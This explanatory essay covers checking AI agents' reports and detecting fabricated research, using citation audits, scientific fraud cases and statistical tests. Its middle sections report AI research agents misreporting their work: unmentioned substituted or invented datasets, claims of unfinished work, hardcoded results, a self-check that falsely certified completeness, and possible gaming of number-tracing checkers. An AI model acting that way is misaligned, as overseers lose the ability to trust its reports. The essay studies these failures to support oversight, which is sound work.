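2. **Do the author, title and venue match?** A link may open a real article that Okafor and Lind didn't write, or one from a different journal. The checker compares each part of the reference with the publisher's record.
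3. **Does the passage support the claim?** The checker gets the text from the publisher, not from the agent's notes, and finds the passage. If Okafor and Lind studied one library for a month, the agent has claimed too much.
4. **Is the quotation word for word?** A program can search for the exact words, ignoring differences in line breaks and quotation marks. Someone then has to check who is speaking, because Okafor and Lind may be quoting a librarian they disagree with.

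A number that the agent calculated itself has no published source, so the checker has to trace it through the agent's files and logs.

### How well programs find invented references

Topaz and colleagues automated the checks for existence and matching in their audit in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They found a fabricated reference in one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. According to the extract in beSpacific, they started with 97.1 million references that came from papers published since 2023 and had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. A program compared each reference with the article its identifier belonged to. Further filters, including a language model, removed apparent mismatches that were only formatting problems or loosely worded titles. The program then searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar.

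The program found no match for 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that 91 percent of the program's positive verdicts were right. The team left out the 23 percent of references without a PubMed identifier. These were mostly websites, books and reports, which may be nearly all that an AI agent's report cites.

The audit also shows why checking a few references isn't enough. The papers averaged about 51 references, and Practical Neurology reports that 91 percent of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. If one reference in a list of 50 is fabricated, someone who checks five at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If two are fabricated, the chance of finding at least one is 19 percent, but a program can check all 50.

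GPTZero's tool raised more false alarms. It flagged 90 of 300 ICLR papers because at least one citation seemed not to exist online, and people confirmed invented references in 50 of them. The other 40 flags (44 percent) were false alarms about invented references, although some of those papers may have contained badly garbled references to real work. Esau and colleagues state that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but they don't describe a test that would support this.

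The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how common the problem is. The tool flagged 40 of the 250 papers without a confirmed fabrication, or 16 percent. Suppose it were run on 10,000 papers, of which one in 277 had a fabricated reference. About 36 papers would be bad, and if the tool still flagged 16 percent of the others, it would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. Only about 2 percent of its flags would be right. Biomedical references may be easier to look up than those in the 250 papers, but the calculation shows why Topaz's team needed so many filters. Someone overseeing a single report can use a much cruder tool, because checking two or three wrong flags takes a few minutes.

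The ICLR sample suggests that one paper in six has an invented reference, far more than one in 277. But Esau and colleagues defined an invented reference more broadly. They included a real paper listed with ten wrong authors, for example, whereas Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if no publication had its title. The ICLR papers were also submissions that the conference hadn't yet accepted. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports at least 100 invented citations across 4,841 papers that another leading AI conference had accepted.

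NeurIPS, the second conference, replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested, as quoted by Fortune (2026), that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. That is a reasonable defence of the paper's results, but it doesn't help a reader who needs the missing source.

### Whether a real source supports the claim

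None of these teams measured how often a real source fails to support the sentence that cites it. This fault may be more common than invented sources in reports by agents that search the web, since an agent that has retrieved real pages has less need to make up a source. Checking only that each source exists would not catch it.

An overseer can estimate how often a particular agent's citations fail to support its claims by drawing 100 citations at random from its reports and having someone who knows the subject read each source. If 12 don't support the claim, the agent's true rate is probably between 7 and 20 percent. If all 100 do, the rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no failures about one time in twenty.

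The overseer can use the same sample to test an LLM judge, which is cheap enough to run on every source. Suppose the judge flags 15 of the 100 citations, including 9 of the 12 bad ones. Its precision is then 60 percent and its recall, the share of the bad ones it found, is 75 percent. The overseer can expect it to miss about a quarter of the unsupported claims and decide whether that is acceptable. The judge needs the original text of each source. If it sees only the agent's summary of an article, it may approve an unsupported claim because the summary contains the same mistake.

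### When someone has to ask

Programs can now search databases, compare references with publishers' records and match quotations at little cost, as long as a person reviews what they flag. LLM judges can do much of the reading, with a person checking a sample. But some claims can't be checked against a document. If the library report quotes Ruth Hallam from an interview and there is no recording, she has to confirm the quotation herself, though software could send the email asking her to.

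Cross writes that fact-checkers often charge from $50 an hour, so an overseer who receives hundreds of reports can't have someone call everyone they mention. Calls are most worthwhile when no recording or published text supports a quotation, or when a claim would damage someone if false. The caller should give the person the exact words or the specific allegation. The caller should also get the number from the library's own switchboard, not from the agent's report, because a supplied number can be part of the deception, as when the one Glass gave for Jukt Micronics belonged to his brother.

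## Tracing each claim to the record of the work

An overseer can check a quotation against the article it came from. When an AI agent reports its own work, such as an experiment or an analysis of library visits, there is no article, so the overseer has to check the report against the files and logs the work left behind. Investigators have checked human researchers' work this way for years, usually with whatever files survived.

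### What spreadsheets showed in the Gino and Ariely cases

In 2012 five behavioural scientists reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top than at the bottom. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, later concluded that two people had independently faked data for two of the paper's three studies.

Francesca Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data for the first study, in which participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) explain in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that the spreadsheet seemed to be sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, except for eight rows. Two had the same participant number and six were out of sequence. Those eight rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

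An Excel file contains a smaller file, calcChain, which lists the cells that contain formulas in the order Excel calculates them. This is initially the order in which they were entered. If someone later moves a row, its formula keeps its old place in the list. Row 70 held participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, row 70 came between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 from the control group. Participant 7 belongs between 3 and 10, so somebody had probably moved the row out of the control group by hand. One of the other rows had moved within its own group, which would not have changed the result. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino denies that the eight rows are suspicious and that calcChain shows tampering.

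The order of formulas can suggest that a row moved, but it can't restore numbers that somebody typed over, so Harvard needed earlier copies of the data. Harvard alleged in its retraction requests that the data Gino had posted differed from the originals, which research assistants or the survey company Qualtrics had collected, The Harvard Crimson reported. For one study, Harvard's report lists 104 altered rows, according to Data Colada. One participant's ratings of her feelings of moral impurity were 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4 in the original data but 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1 in the posted file. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies misconduct and is suing the university.

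The lawsuit has led to a second dispute about a file. In October 2023 Gino announced that Harvard had used the wrong dataset for the 2012 study and that she had found the right one, which matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated it to suggest that a research assistant had sent her altered data (Poets&Quants, 2025). *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) goes through the report of Harvard's forensic expert. The date inside the Excel file showed that someone last saved it on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system dated it to July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's, so the operating system's date should never be the older one. The expert concluded that someone had changed it by hand. The laptop's activity log also recorded that someone plugged in a USB drive on the evening of 23 September and, 18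 seconds later, copied the file over an older one with the same name. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her former office.

The expert could question the file's date only because the laptop kept other records of the same events. An AI agent with permission to write files can also overwrite one or change its date. Its overseer can avoid such an investigation by having software copy each result file, as soon as a program produces it, to a place where the agent can't write.

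The third study in the 2012 paper used odometer readings from an insurance company's customers, and Dan Ariely of Duke University supervised it. Data Colada showed in 2021 that the data were fabricated. Half of the initial readings were in the font Calibri, and each had a counterpart in another font, Cambria, that was at most 1,000 miles higher. Somebody had apparently duplicated the customers and added a random number to each copied reading. Emails and file metadata show that the data reached the other authors from Ariely's computer, but Data Colada doesn't claim to know who fabricated them, and Ariely has denied doing so.

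A 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did better at proofreading when each task had its own deadline. The problem here was in the data file itself, which matched the paper's numbers almost perfectly. In 2006 the economist Kyle Hyndman received the spreadsheets from Ariely's email account, and Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) used them in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* to reproduce every average in the paper's main figure. But in the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had made the same number of corrections in each of the three documents as someone exactly ten places away in the list, which is very hard to explain if the participants were real.

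Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, wrote that the records he still had were not enough to answer the questions about the data. A checker who only compared the paper with its spreadsheet would have approved it.

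Forensic details such as fonts and formula order tend to come second in these investigations. Nelson has said that most of Data Colada's cases came from careful reading, not technical analysis, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Other AI Is Academic Integrity*.

### The dataset behind a celebrated paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rogers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a large American company's research laboratory. He reported that the laboratory's 1,018 scientists discovered 44 percent more new materials with help from an AI tool. Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. At the time there was little good evidence on whether AI speeds up science, and the paper seemed to supply it.

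The paper did not name the company, so readers could examine the statistical methods but could not ask the laboratory whether the experiment had happened. In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the field questioned how the AI tool worked and how the laboratory could have made such gains. MIT reviewed the paper and announced in May that it had no confidence in where the data came from or in their reliability or validity. It cited student privacy law and did not publish its findings, so outsiders still don't know how much of the dataset, if any, was real.

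Janet Cooke's editors also couldn't check her story, because its subjects were anonymous. In both cases, someone could have insisted on learning a name while agreeing to keep it secret from the public. A supervisor could have settled the matter before the paper's release by asking the company whether it had supplied the data. Similarly, if an AI agent reports an analysis of a dataset, its overseer should find out where the agent got the file and whether the same file is available from that source.

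### How much an auditor learns from the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a fuller record helps. They studied two AI systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them, and looked for four faults:

- choosing easy tests
- training a program on the data meant for testing it
- misusing or substituting measures of success
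- trying many versions and reporting only the one with the best test score

For each fault, a language model judged 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

One of their experiments suggests why reading the paper alone helped so little. They randomly reversed 20 percent of the correct answers in a test, so a program that had learned the task should have scored about 80 percent. In two runs, one of the AI systems reported 100 percent. It often used only part of the dataset it had received, or made up a new one, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Anyone reading such a paper would see an excellent score and need the code to find out which data the program had loaded.

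Even with the logs, the auditor was not very reliable. It was right 74 percent of the time, missing 22 percent of the faulty projects and flagging 30 percent of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults themselves and edited the logs to match, so the logs were accurate about those faults, as a real agent's log may not be. But they used a model from early 2025, and a current one might make better use of the same logs.

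*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 117 computer science papers that three agents wrote for the study. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. But this reviewer hardly distinguished between human papers that the conference had accepted and those it had rejected. Other AI reviewers, which also had read-only access to the code and results, gave all three agents lower scores.

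Zhang and colleagues then inspected every paper themselves. They found results or settings that did not match the files in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. These rates differ so much that an average across AI agents would be a poor estimate for any one of them. An overseer has to measure the agent in use, and measure it again when the model changes.

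### What the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* found

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set agents a more demanding task. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and stated what a good follow-up would have to establish. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers.

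Each project had its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions for the LLM judge. The agents received the rubric's requirements before they started. One integrity question was whether the code did what the paper described. A paper failed the integrity check if it failed any of these questions.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two contained results the agent had written directly into the code and presented as computed.

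Failing a paper for a single fault makes the result look worse than some of the faults deserve. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalysed the verdicts, mention a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. When Lee and colleagues required papers to pass only 90 percent of the integrity questions, the number that passed rose from 21 to 31, but six of the nine agents still had no passing papers. Strict grading therefore explains only a small part of the failures.

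The choice of judge matters more. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with the others, and its own did best, with 11 of 15 passing. When Claude Opus 5.5 re-graded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two disagreed on eight. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so bias towards its own papers probably doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's result. No human experts settled the disagreements, so we don't know which judge's pass rate is more accurate.

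### Checking which result a number belongs to

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to find out what was wrong with the unsupported ones. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of the results to the right place in the agent's files. Of the other 53, 47 appeared elsewhere in the files and only six appeared in none of them. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations a quantum computer would need, but the matching number in the files was a program's running time of 1.57 seconds. Another credited its own method with a score from the method it was supposed to improve on.

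A program that simply searches an agent's files for each number rarely catches this fault. It accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that nearly any value will match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88 percent still matched an entry somewhere.

They therefore wrote a checker with three steps:

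1. **Matching rule.** The checker looks in the result files for values that round to the reported number. For example, 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04 percent. It ignores the agent's code and notes.
2. **Context score.** It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to the value in the file. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the two sets combined and B is the number of words around the claim. The best-scoring match must reach at least 0.12.
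3. **Decoy test.** It repeats the first two steps with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. The reported number must score higher than all of them.

The checker certifies a number that passes all three steps. One paper reported that a quantity called half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries in the agent's files. The better match, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of an experiment. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, chosen before the program ran. It scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human labellers agreed with both decisions.

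The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and people had traced 78 of those to the right source, a precision of 92 percent. The context score accounted for most of this precision. The decoy test hardly affected precision on the agents' real claims, but it matters if an agent invents a number that happens to resemble a real one. The test reduced the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker certified from 19 percent to 1.3 percent.

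The checker would probably miss the Northgate error in the library report. Suppose the words around the 12.4 percent figure are "visits", "Northgate", "branch" and "rose", and the labels on the matching figure are "visits", "Southgate", "branch" and "change". They share two words out of six, so the score is 2 ÷ √(6 × 4), or about 0.41, well above the threshold. The figure would also pass the decoy test unless another branch had a very similar figure. For a small table, it is safer to find Northgate's row first and then read its figure.

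Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with an LLM verifier, a language model given the same passages and file entries as the human labellers. The verifier recognised 95 percent of the traceable results, about twice as many as the checker did. But it accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, all of them real numbers in the wrong place, while the checker accepted seven. The verifier rejected all six numbers that had no source, which suggests that it detects a missing source more reliably than a wrong one, though six is a very small sample.

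### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 results uncertified, and people could trace 80 of them. Treating "not certified" as "false" would therefore have been wrong in about 63 percent of those cases. Sometimes the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. In other cases the files had vague labels, or many similar results with similar labels.

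An overseer should therefore use a certificate to save work and treat a missing one as a reason to look further. In a typical paper from the test, the checker would certify about a quarter of the results. An LLM verifier could then sort the rest for a person to review. When the verifier approved a number the checker had not certified, it was right 80 percent of the time.

Agents can make their reports much easier to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend giving each result a descriptive label and having a program insert numbers from the result files, so that the agent doesn't retype them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. The program would still need to select the right result, but a wrong selection would be visible in the code.

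### Records too long to read

The agents in *Into the Unknown* worked for a total of 1,943 hours, and nobody could read everything they left behind. The checker failed to process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large. The LLM judge finished all of them, but it had only two or three questions per paper about where the numbers came from, while the papers the checker processed contained an average of 147 numerical claims. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well on the judge's questions, but the checker certified only 14 percent of their numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers had a similar integrity score from the judge, and the checker certified 63 percent of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may report its main results more carefully than its others, but they have not labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

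Starting from the report is more practical than starting from the first line of the log. A person can trace only the numbers that the conclusions depend on, plus a random sample of the others. But this won't reveal work that the agent left out of the report, such as the fifth library branch. To find that, the person needs a list of every experiment or dataset in the log and an explanation for each one missing from the report. Software can usually produce the list, because each experiment begins with a command.

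### Files that the agent wrote

Lee and colleagues describe an agent that checked its work against an incomplete list. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two sizes, but its program for launching the experiments left out all four at the smaller size. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, using the same incomplete list. That program reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete. The agent relied on this result in later reviews and never ran the missing four. Comparing the results with the original plan would have exposed the gap. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks of some kind in 58.

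Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would certify an invented number if an agent typed it into a result file with a fitting label, because the checker doesn't verify how numbers got into the file. A person could trace the few most important numbers through a log that the agent can't edit, though tracing every number would take too long.

This matters more if developers reward agents for passing the check. An agent might then learn to write labels that resemble its sentences, whether or not the numbers belong together. None of these experiments tested agents with an incentive to fool the checker, so its 92 percent precision may not hold for such agents.

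### Work done away from the computer

A log of commands cannot show whether a librarian counted the visitors properly or a technician measured the right sample. If a technician types the measurements into a spreadsheet and an agent analyses them, the log begins with the spreadsheet. Toner-Rogers's readers had the same problem, since they could examine only what came after the data had supposedly left the company.

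Sometimes another organisation has a record of what happened. *The New York Times* used phone and expense records to establish where its reporter Jayson Blair had really been. An agent that emails or phones people leaves similar records with the companies that carry the messages, and a laboratory instrument may store its own readings. An overseer can request these without going through the agent. If no such record exists, someone has to ask the people who were there.

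### Results that are traceable but wrong

An agent can report exactly what it did and still have done the wrong experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Codex had the fewest mismatches between its papers and files, but they judged the experiments in 41 percent of its papers too limited. Many used a single small dataset or were presented as pilot studies. In *Into the Unknown*, none of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check met every condition the scientists had set for a successful follow-up.

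The library report could have this problem too. Suppose the agent corrects Northgate's increase to 3.1 percent, and the figure traces back to the electronic counter at the door. If the eight weeks of late opening fell during the school exam season, the reading room might have been fuller anyway. The spreadsheet wouldn't show this, but a librarian would probably think of it and could suggest a comparison with the same eight weeks a year earlier.

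## Looking for numbers and images that cannot be real

Tracing a result requires a record of the work, which journal readers rarely have and an agent's overseer sometimes lacks. Statisticians and volunteer investigators have devised tests that don't need one. Some find arithmetically impossible numbers, and others find patterns that real measurements would almost never produce.

### Averages that no set of answers can give

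Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check and called it the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

An average of 28 whole-number answers, rounded to two decimals, can have only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99. Someone who invented an average without thinking about this would pick an impossible one about 72 percent of the time. With 100 or more answers, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect an invented average.

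Honest authors often fail the test because of a typing mistake or a missing answer they didn't mention. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, reports that Brown and Heathers tested 71 psychology papers and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. Crone compared 70 psychology papers journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers. About 98 percent of the averages passed in both groups. The retracted papers even had fewer mistakes in their statistical tests, 5.9 percent compared with 9.3 percent.

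Crone had to estimate many of the group sizes, which makes the GRIM comparison less reliable. But fabricated papers might pass the test because an average calculated from invented individual answers is always possible. The same is true of an average that an AI agent computes from a fake dataset. The GRIM test can catch an agent only if the agent writes a made-up average directly into its report.

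### First and last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement usually carries no information, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear there about equally often. If an electronic counter at a library door records between 300 and 900 visits a day, about 20 of 200 daily counts should end in each digit, and it would be very surprising if 38 ended in the same one. People who make up numbers may favour certain digits or avoid repeating them, which would make the last digits uneven. But real counts can also have uneven last digits if a librarian estimates the number of visitors, because the librarian will probably round to the nearest five or ten.

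Another test uses first digits. In collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, such as the populations of towns, about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for a first digit *a* as log₁₀((*a* + 1)/*a*). Fraud examiners use it on financial records. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that it rarely suits psychology, because it needs at least 250 observations and a very wide range of values. A seven-point questionnaire can't provide that range.

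### Schön's curves and Bik's photographs

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, became famous around 2000 for experiments with transistors and superconductors made from organic materials. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce his results. In 2002 the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs in several of his papers had identical noise, the small random wiggles in a measured curve. Two devices may behave alike, but the noise should differ even between two measurements of the same device.

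Schön said he had mixed up some figures, which could explain one repeated graph, but the critics kept finding more. Bell Labs appointed an outside committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, which asked for the original data. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted almost all his data files, saying his computer lacked space. The committee still found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Labs fired him. The published graphs were strong evidence on their own because they showed the same curves for different materials and conditions.

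Copied photographs can also expose a fabricator. Biologists often publish photographs of cells or protein bands, and reusing an old one is much less work than running an experiment. Microbiologist Elisabeth Bik examined 20,621 biomedical papers by eye, and her colleagues Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang checked her findings. They reported in 2016 that 3.8 percent of the papers contained inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation, such as rotation or alteration of the copy. The others could be accidents, since a researcher can easily pick the wrong file from hundreds of similar ones. Their search could not detect an invented image that appeared only once.

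Software now does much of this checking. Gerhard's *Detection or Deception* describes Proofig, a program that compares the images in a paper with one another and with millions of freely available images online. It can't access images behind paywalls. The American Association for Cancer Research began using it in 2021, and the *Science* journals adopted it later. Proofig's founder says that it only highlights potential problems and that editors and authors must decide what they mean.

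### Fujii's trials and Carlisle's test

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of drugs that prevent vomiting after surgery. In April 2000, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues pointed out in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting by Fujii* that headaches were almost equally common in every treatment group. In the full title, they called his data "incredibly nice". Fujii replied in the same journal. According to *Too good to be true*, an article in a Norwegian medical journal, the critics found further discrepancies the next year, but nothing happened and Fujii continued to publish.

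John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, later developed a more general test. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so before treatment the groups should differ in age, weight and other traits by about as much as chance produces. His test flags trials in which the groups are too similar or too different.

Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, whose ages have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 12 years. By chance alone, the groups' average ages would differ by more than 2.4 years in about a third of such trials, and by less than 0.3 years in about a tenth. A difference under 0.3 years is unremarkable in one trial, but the probability of it occurring by chance in all of ten separate trials by the same author is about one in ten billion.

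Carlisle (2012) analyzed 168 of Fujii's trials and concluded that the data were too unusual to have come from random sampling and that reviews of the evidence should exclude these trials. His first method overstated how unusual some of the trials were. A later analysis using computer simulations reduced the number of trials with a probability below 1 in 100,000 from 24 to 12. But taken together, the 158 trials it covered were still almost impossible to explain by chance.

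In July 2011, other journals had already asked Fujii's employer, Toho University, to investigate, according to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists (2012). The society set up its own committee, which examined 212 papers and searched for notebooks, original data and hospital records. For instance, it compared the number of dogs reported in Fujii's animal studies with the number his laboratory had used. Journals eventually retracted 183 of his papers. Kranke and colleagues had published their warning twelve years earlier, but establishing what Fujii had done required an investigation with access to his hospitals and laboratories.

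Carlisle then applied his test to trials by people nobody had accused. His survey covered eight leading journals and used a threshold of one in 10,000 (Retraction Watch, 2017). *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the survey analysed 5,087 trials and flagged about 1.6 percent of the unretracted ones, or roughly 80. Chance alone should have produced about one.

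That leaves about 80 trials with something wrong, but not necessarily fabrication. One was PREDIMED, a famous Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, in which the test had detected an honest mistake. When the researchers checked, they found that some sites had not randomised people properly. For example, some members of the same household had received the same diet, and one site had assigned whole clinics to a diet. The researchers retracted the paper and published a corrected version in 2018.

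### Sanna, Smeesters and results that were too similar

Uri Simonsohn noticed that the standard deviations in a paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues were oddly similar across groups. The researchers had predicted that people in a high place would behave more kindly. In one experiment, participants stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ground level, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The average amounts in the three groups ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams.

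In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) tested whether this was a coincidence. A standard deviation calculated from a sample varies by chance. With 15 people per group, it would typically be off by about 4.6 grams (25.11 ÷ √30), but the three published standard deviations differed by only about half a gram. Simonsohn simulated 100,000 sets of three random groups, assuming that the true spread was identical in all three. This assumption favoured Sanna, because real groups are unlikely to have exactly the same spread. Even so, only 1.3 percent of the simulated sets had standard deviations as similar as the published ones.

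A result like that is too common to justify accusing anyone. Simonsohn therefore combined it with two other experiments in the paper, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar overall. He also checked whether measurements of this kind naturally produce such similar standard deviations. Other researchers using similar methods had reported much more varied ones, but those in Sanna's other papers were also too similar.

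In a paper by Dirk Smeesters, the averages were too similar. Smeesters gave 169 people instructions in coloured folders, followed by a 20-question quiz. He predicted that six groups would do well and six badly, and within each set of six the average scores were nearly equal. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as close.

Simonsohn then obtained the data file and found a separate problem. The scores within each group were spread too evenly, and no score occurred more than three times in any of the 12 groups. None of the 100,000 simulations reproduced both problems at once. Smeesters suggested that he might have marked two quiz questions wrongly, but Simonsohn points out that marking errors would normally make the averages vary more.

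In *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times*, Yong (2012) reports that Smeesters told a university committee he had left out data to get a significant result. He could not produce the raw data behind the findings, and he resigned, but he did not admit inventing anything. Statistics can show that a set of numbers almost certainly did not come from honest random sampling, but they usually cannot show what someone did instead.

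Simonsohn concluded that journals should require authors to publish their data, because a full dataset allows many more tests than a table of averages. The journal *Anaesthesia* found false data in 44 percent of 153 submitted trials for which it examined individual patients' records, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The journal did not choose these trials at random, so the figure does not apply to trials in general. *Can I trust this paper?* describes an editor, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, who asked for the data behind 41 suspiciously beautiful papers. Authors withdrew 21 of the papers at once, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or didn't match the results. Some of those authors may have just kept poor records.

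### Researchers who invented data for an experiment

Famous cases don't show how often these tests work, because fabricators who pass them are rarely exposed. To find out, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues paid researchers to invent data and offered a bonus for the fakes that were hardest to detect (*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, 2019).

In Hartgerink and colleagues' first experiment, 39 psychologists invented averages and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence people's estimates. The researchers compared these with results from 36 real laboratories. The best test, which looked for standard deviations that were too similar, caught nine of the 39 fakes and flagged none of the real datasets. It worked only when the researchers tested each experimental condition separately. When they wrongly assumed that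 every condition had the same true spread, one version of the test flagged all 39 fakes and all 36 real datasets.

The invented effects also tended to be too large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical invented effect was 0.89 and the typical real one was 0.66. Crone found the same tendency in real misconduct cases, where the typical difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. But when Crone tested retracted papers one at a time, only 19 of 36 had effects significantly larger than those in similar papers. A real discovery can also produce a large effect.

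In the second experiment, 28 researchers invented reaction times for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. This is slower if the word spells a different colour. Each researcher had to supply an average and a standard deviation for 25 imaginary participants in two conditions. Having data on individuals made detection much easier:

| Test | How it did on 28 fake and 21 real datasets |
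|---|---|
| Spread of the standard deviations | Separated every fake from every real dataset |
| Size of the effect | Only three fakes fell within the range of the real datasets |
| Relations between averages and standard deviations | Ranged from little better than guessing to good |
| Last digits | Caught at most two fakes and wrongly flagged up to two real datasets |
| First digits of the averages | Flagged every fake and every real dataset |

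Hartgerink and colleagues achieved the perfect score in the first row because they had real datasets to compare with the fabricated ones. At the usual statistical threshold, the same test would also have flagged every real dataset. They argue against using these tests to screen papers automatically, and recommend comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic.

Running many tests on every report also raises the risk of false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5 percent of honest datasets, an honest dataset has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. An overseer should choose a few tests that suit the data and use a strict threshold, as Carlisle did.

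### When a program invents the data

Most of these tests rely on one of two human habits. People imitate chance badly, usually by making their numbers too even. People asked to imagine four coin tosses rarely imagine four heads or four tails, although real tosses produce one or the other an eighth of the time. People also copy, because making a convincing new curve or photograph takes time.

An AI agent doesn't have to do either. It can write a line of code that draws numbers from a suitable random distribution, and it can generate a new curve as easily as it can copy an old one. Some of the researchers in Hartgerink's experiments also used random-number generators. This made their exaggerated effects harder to detect in the first experiment but made little difference in the second. Both comparisons involved few people, so they don't settle how much a generator helps. A generator supplies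 realistic variation, but the user still chooses the average and the effect, and can choose unrealistic ones.

Researchers have recently used language models to produce whole datasets. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o generate records of surgical patients and compared them with a real database. The records were much more realistic when the model was given summary statistics from the real patients. Fake records have a legitimate use, since they let researchers test software without exposing anyone's medical history, but a fabricator could also generate them from the averages in a published paper.

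Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, also examined how the variables were related. They calculated summary statistics for 12 variables, such as age, length of stay and days until surgery, from 1,000 real Japanese patients with hip fractures. They gave these statistics to three language models and instructed them to make the relations between variables clinically plausible. Each model then generated records for 1,000 synthetic patients.

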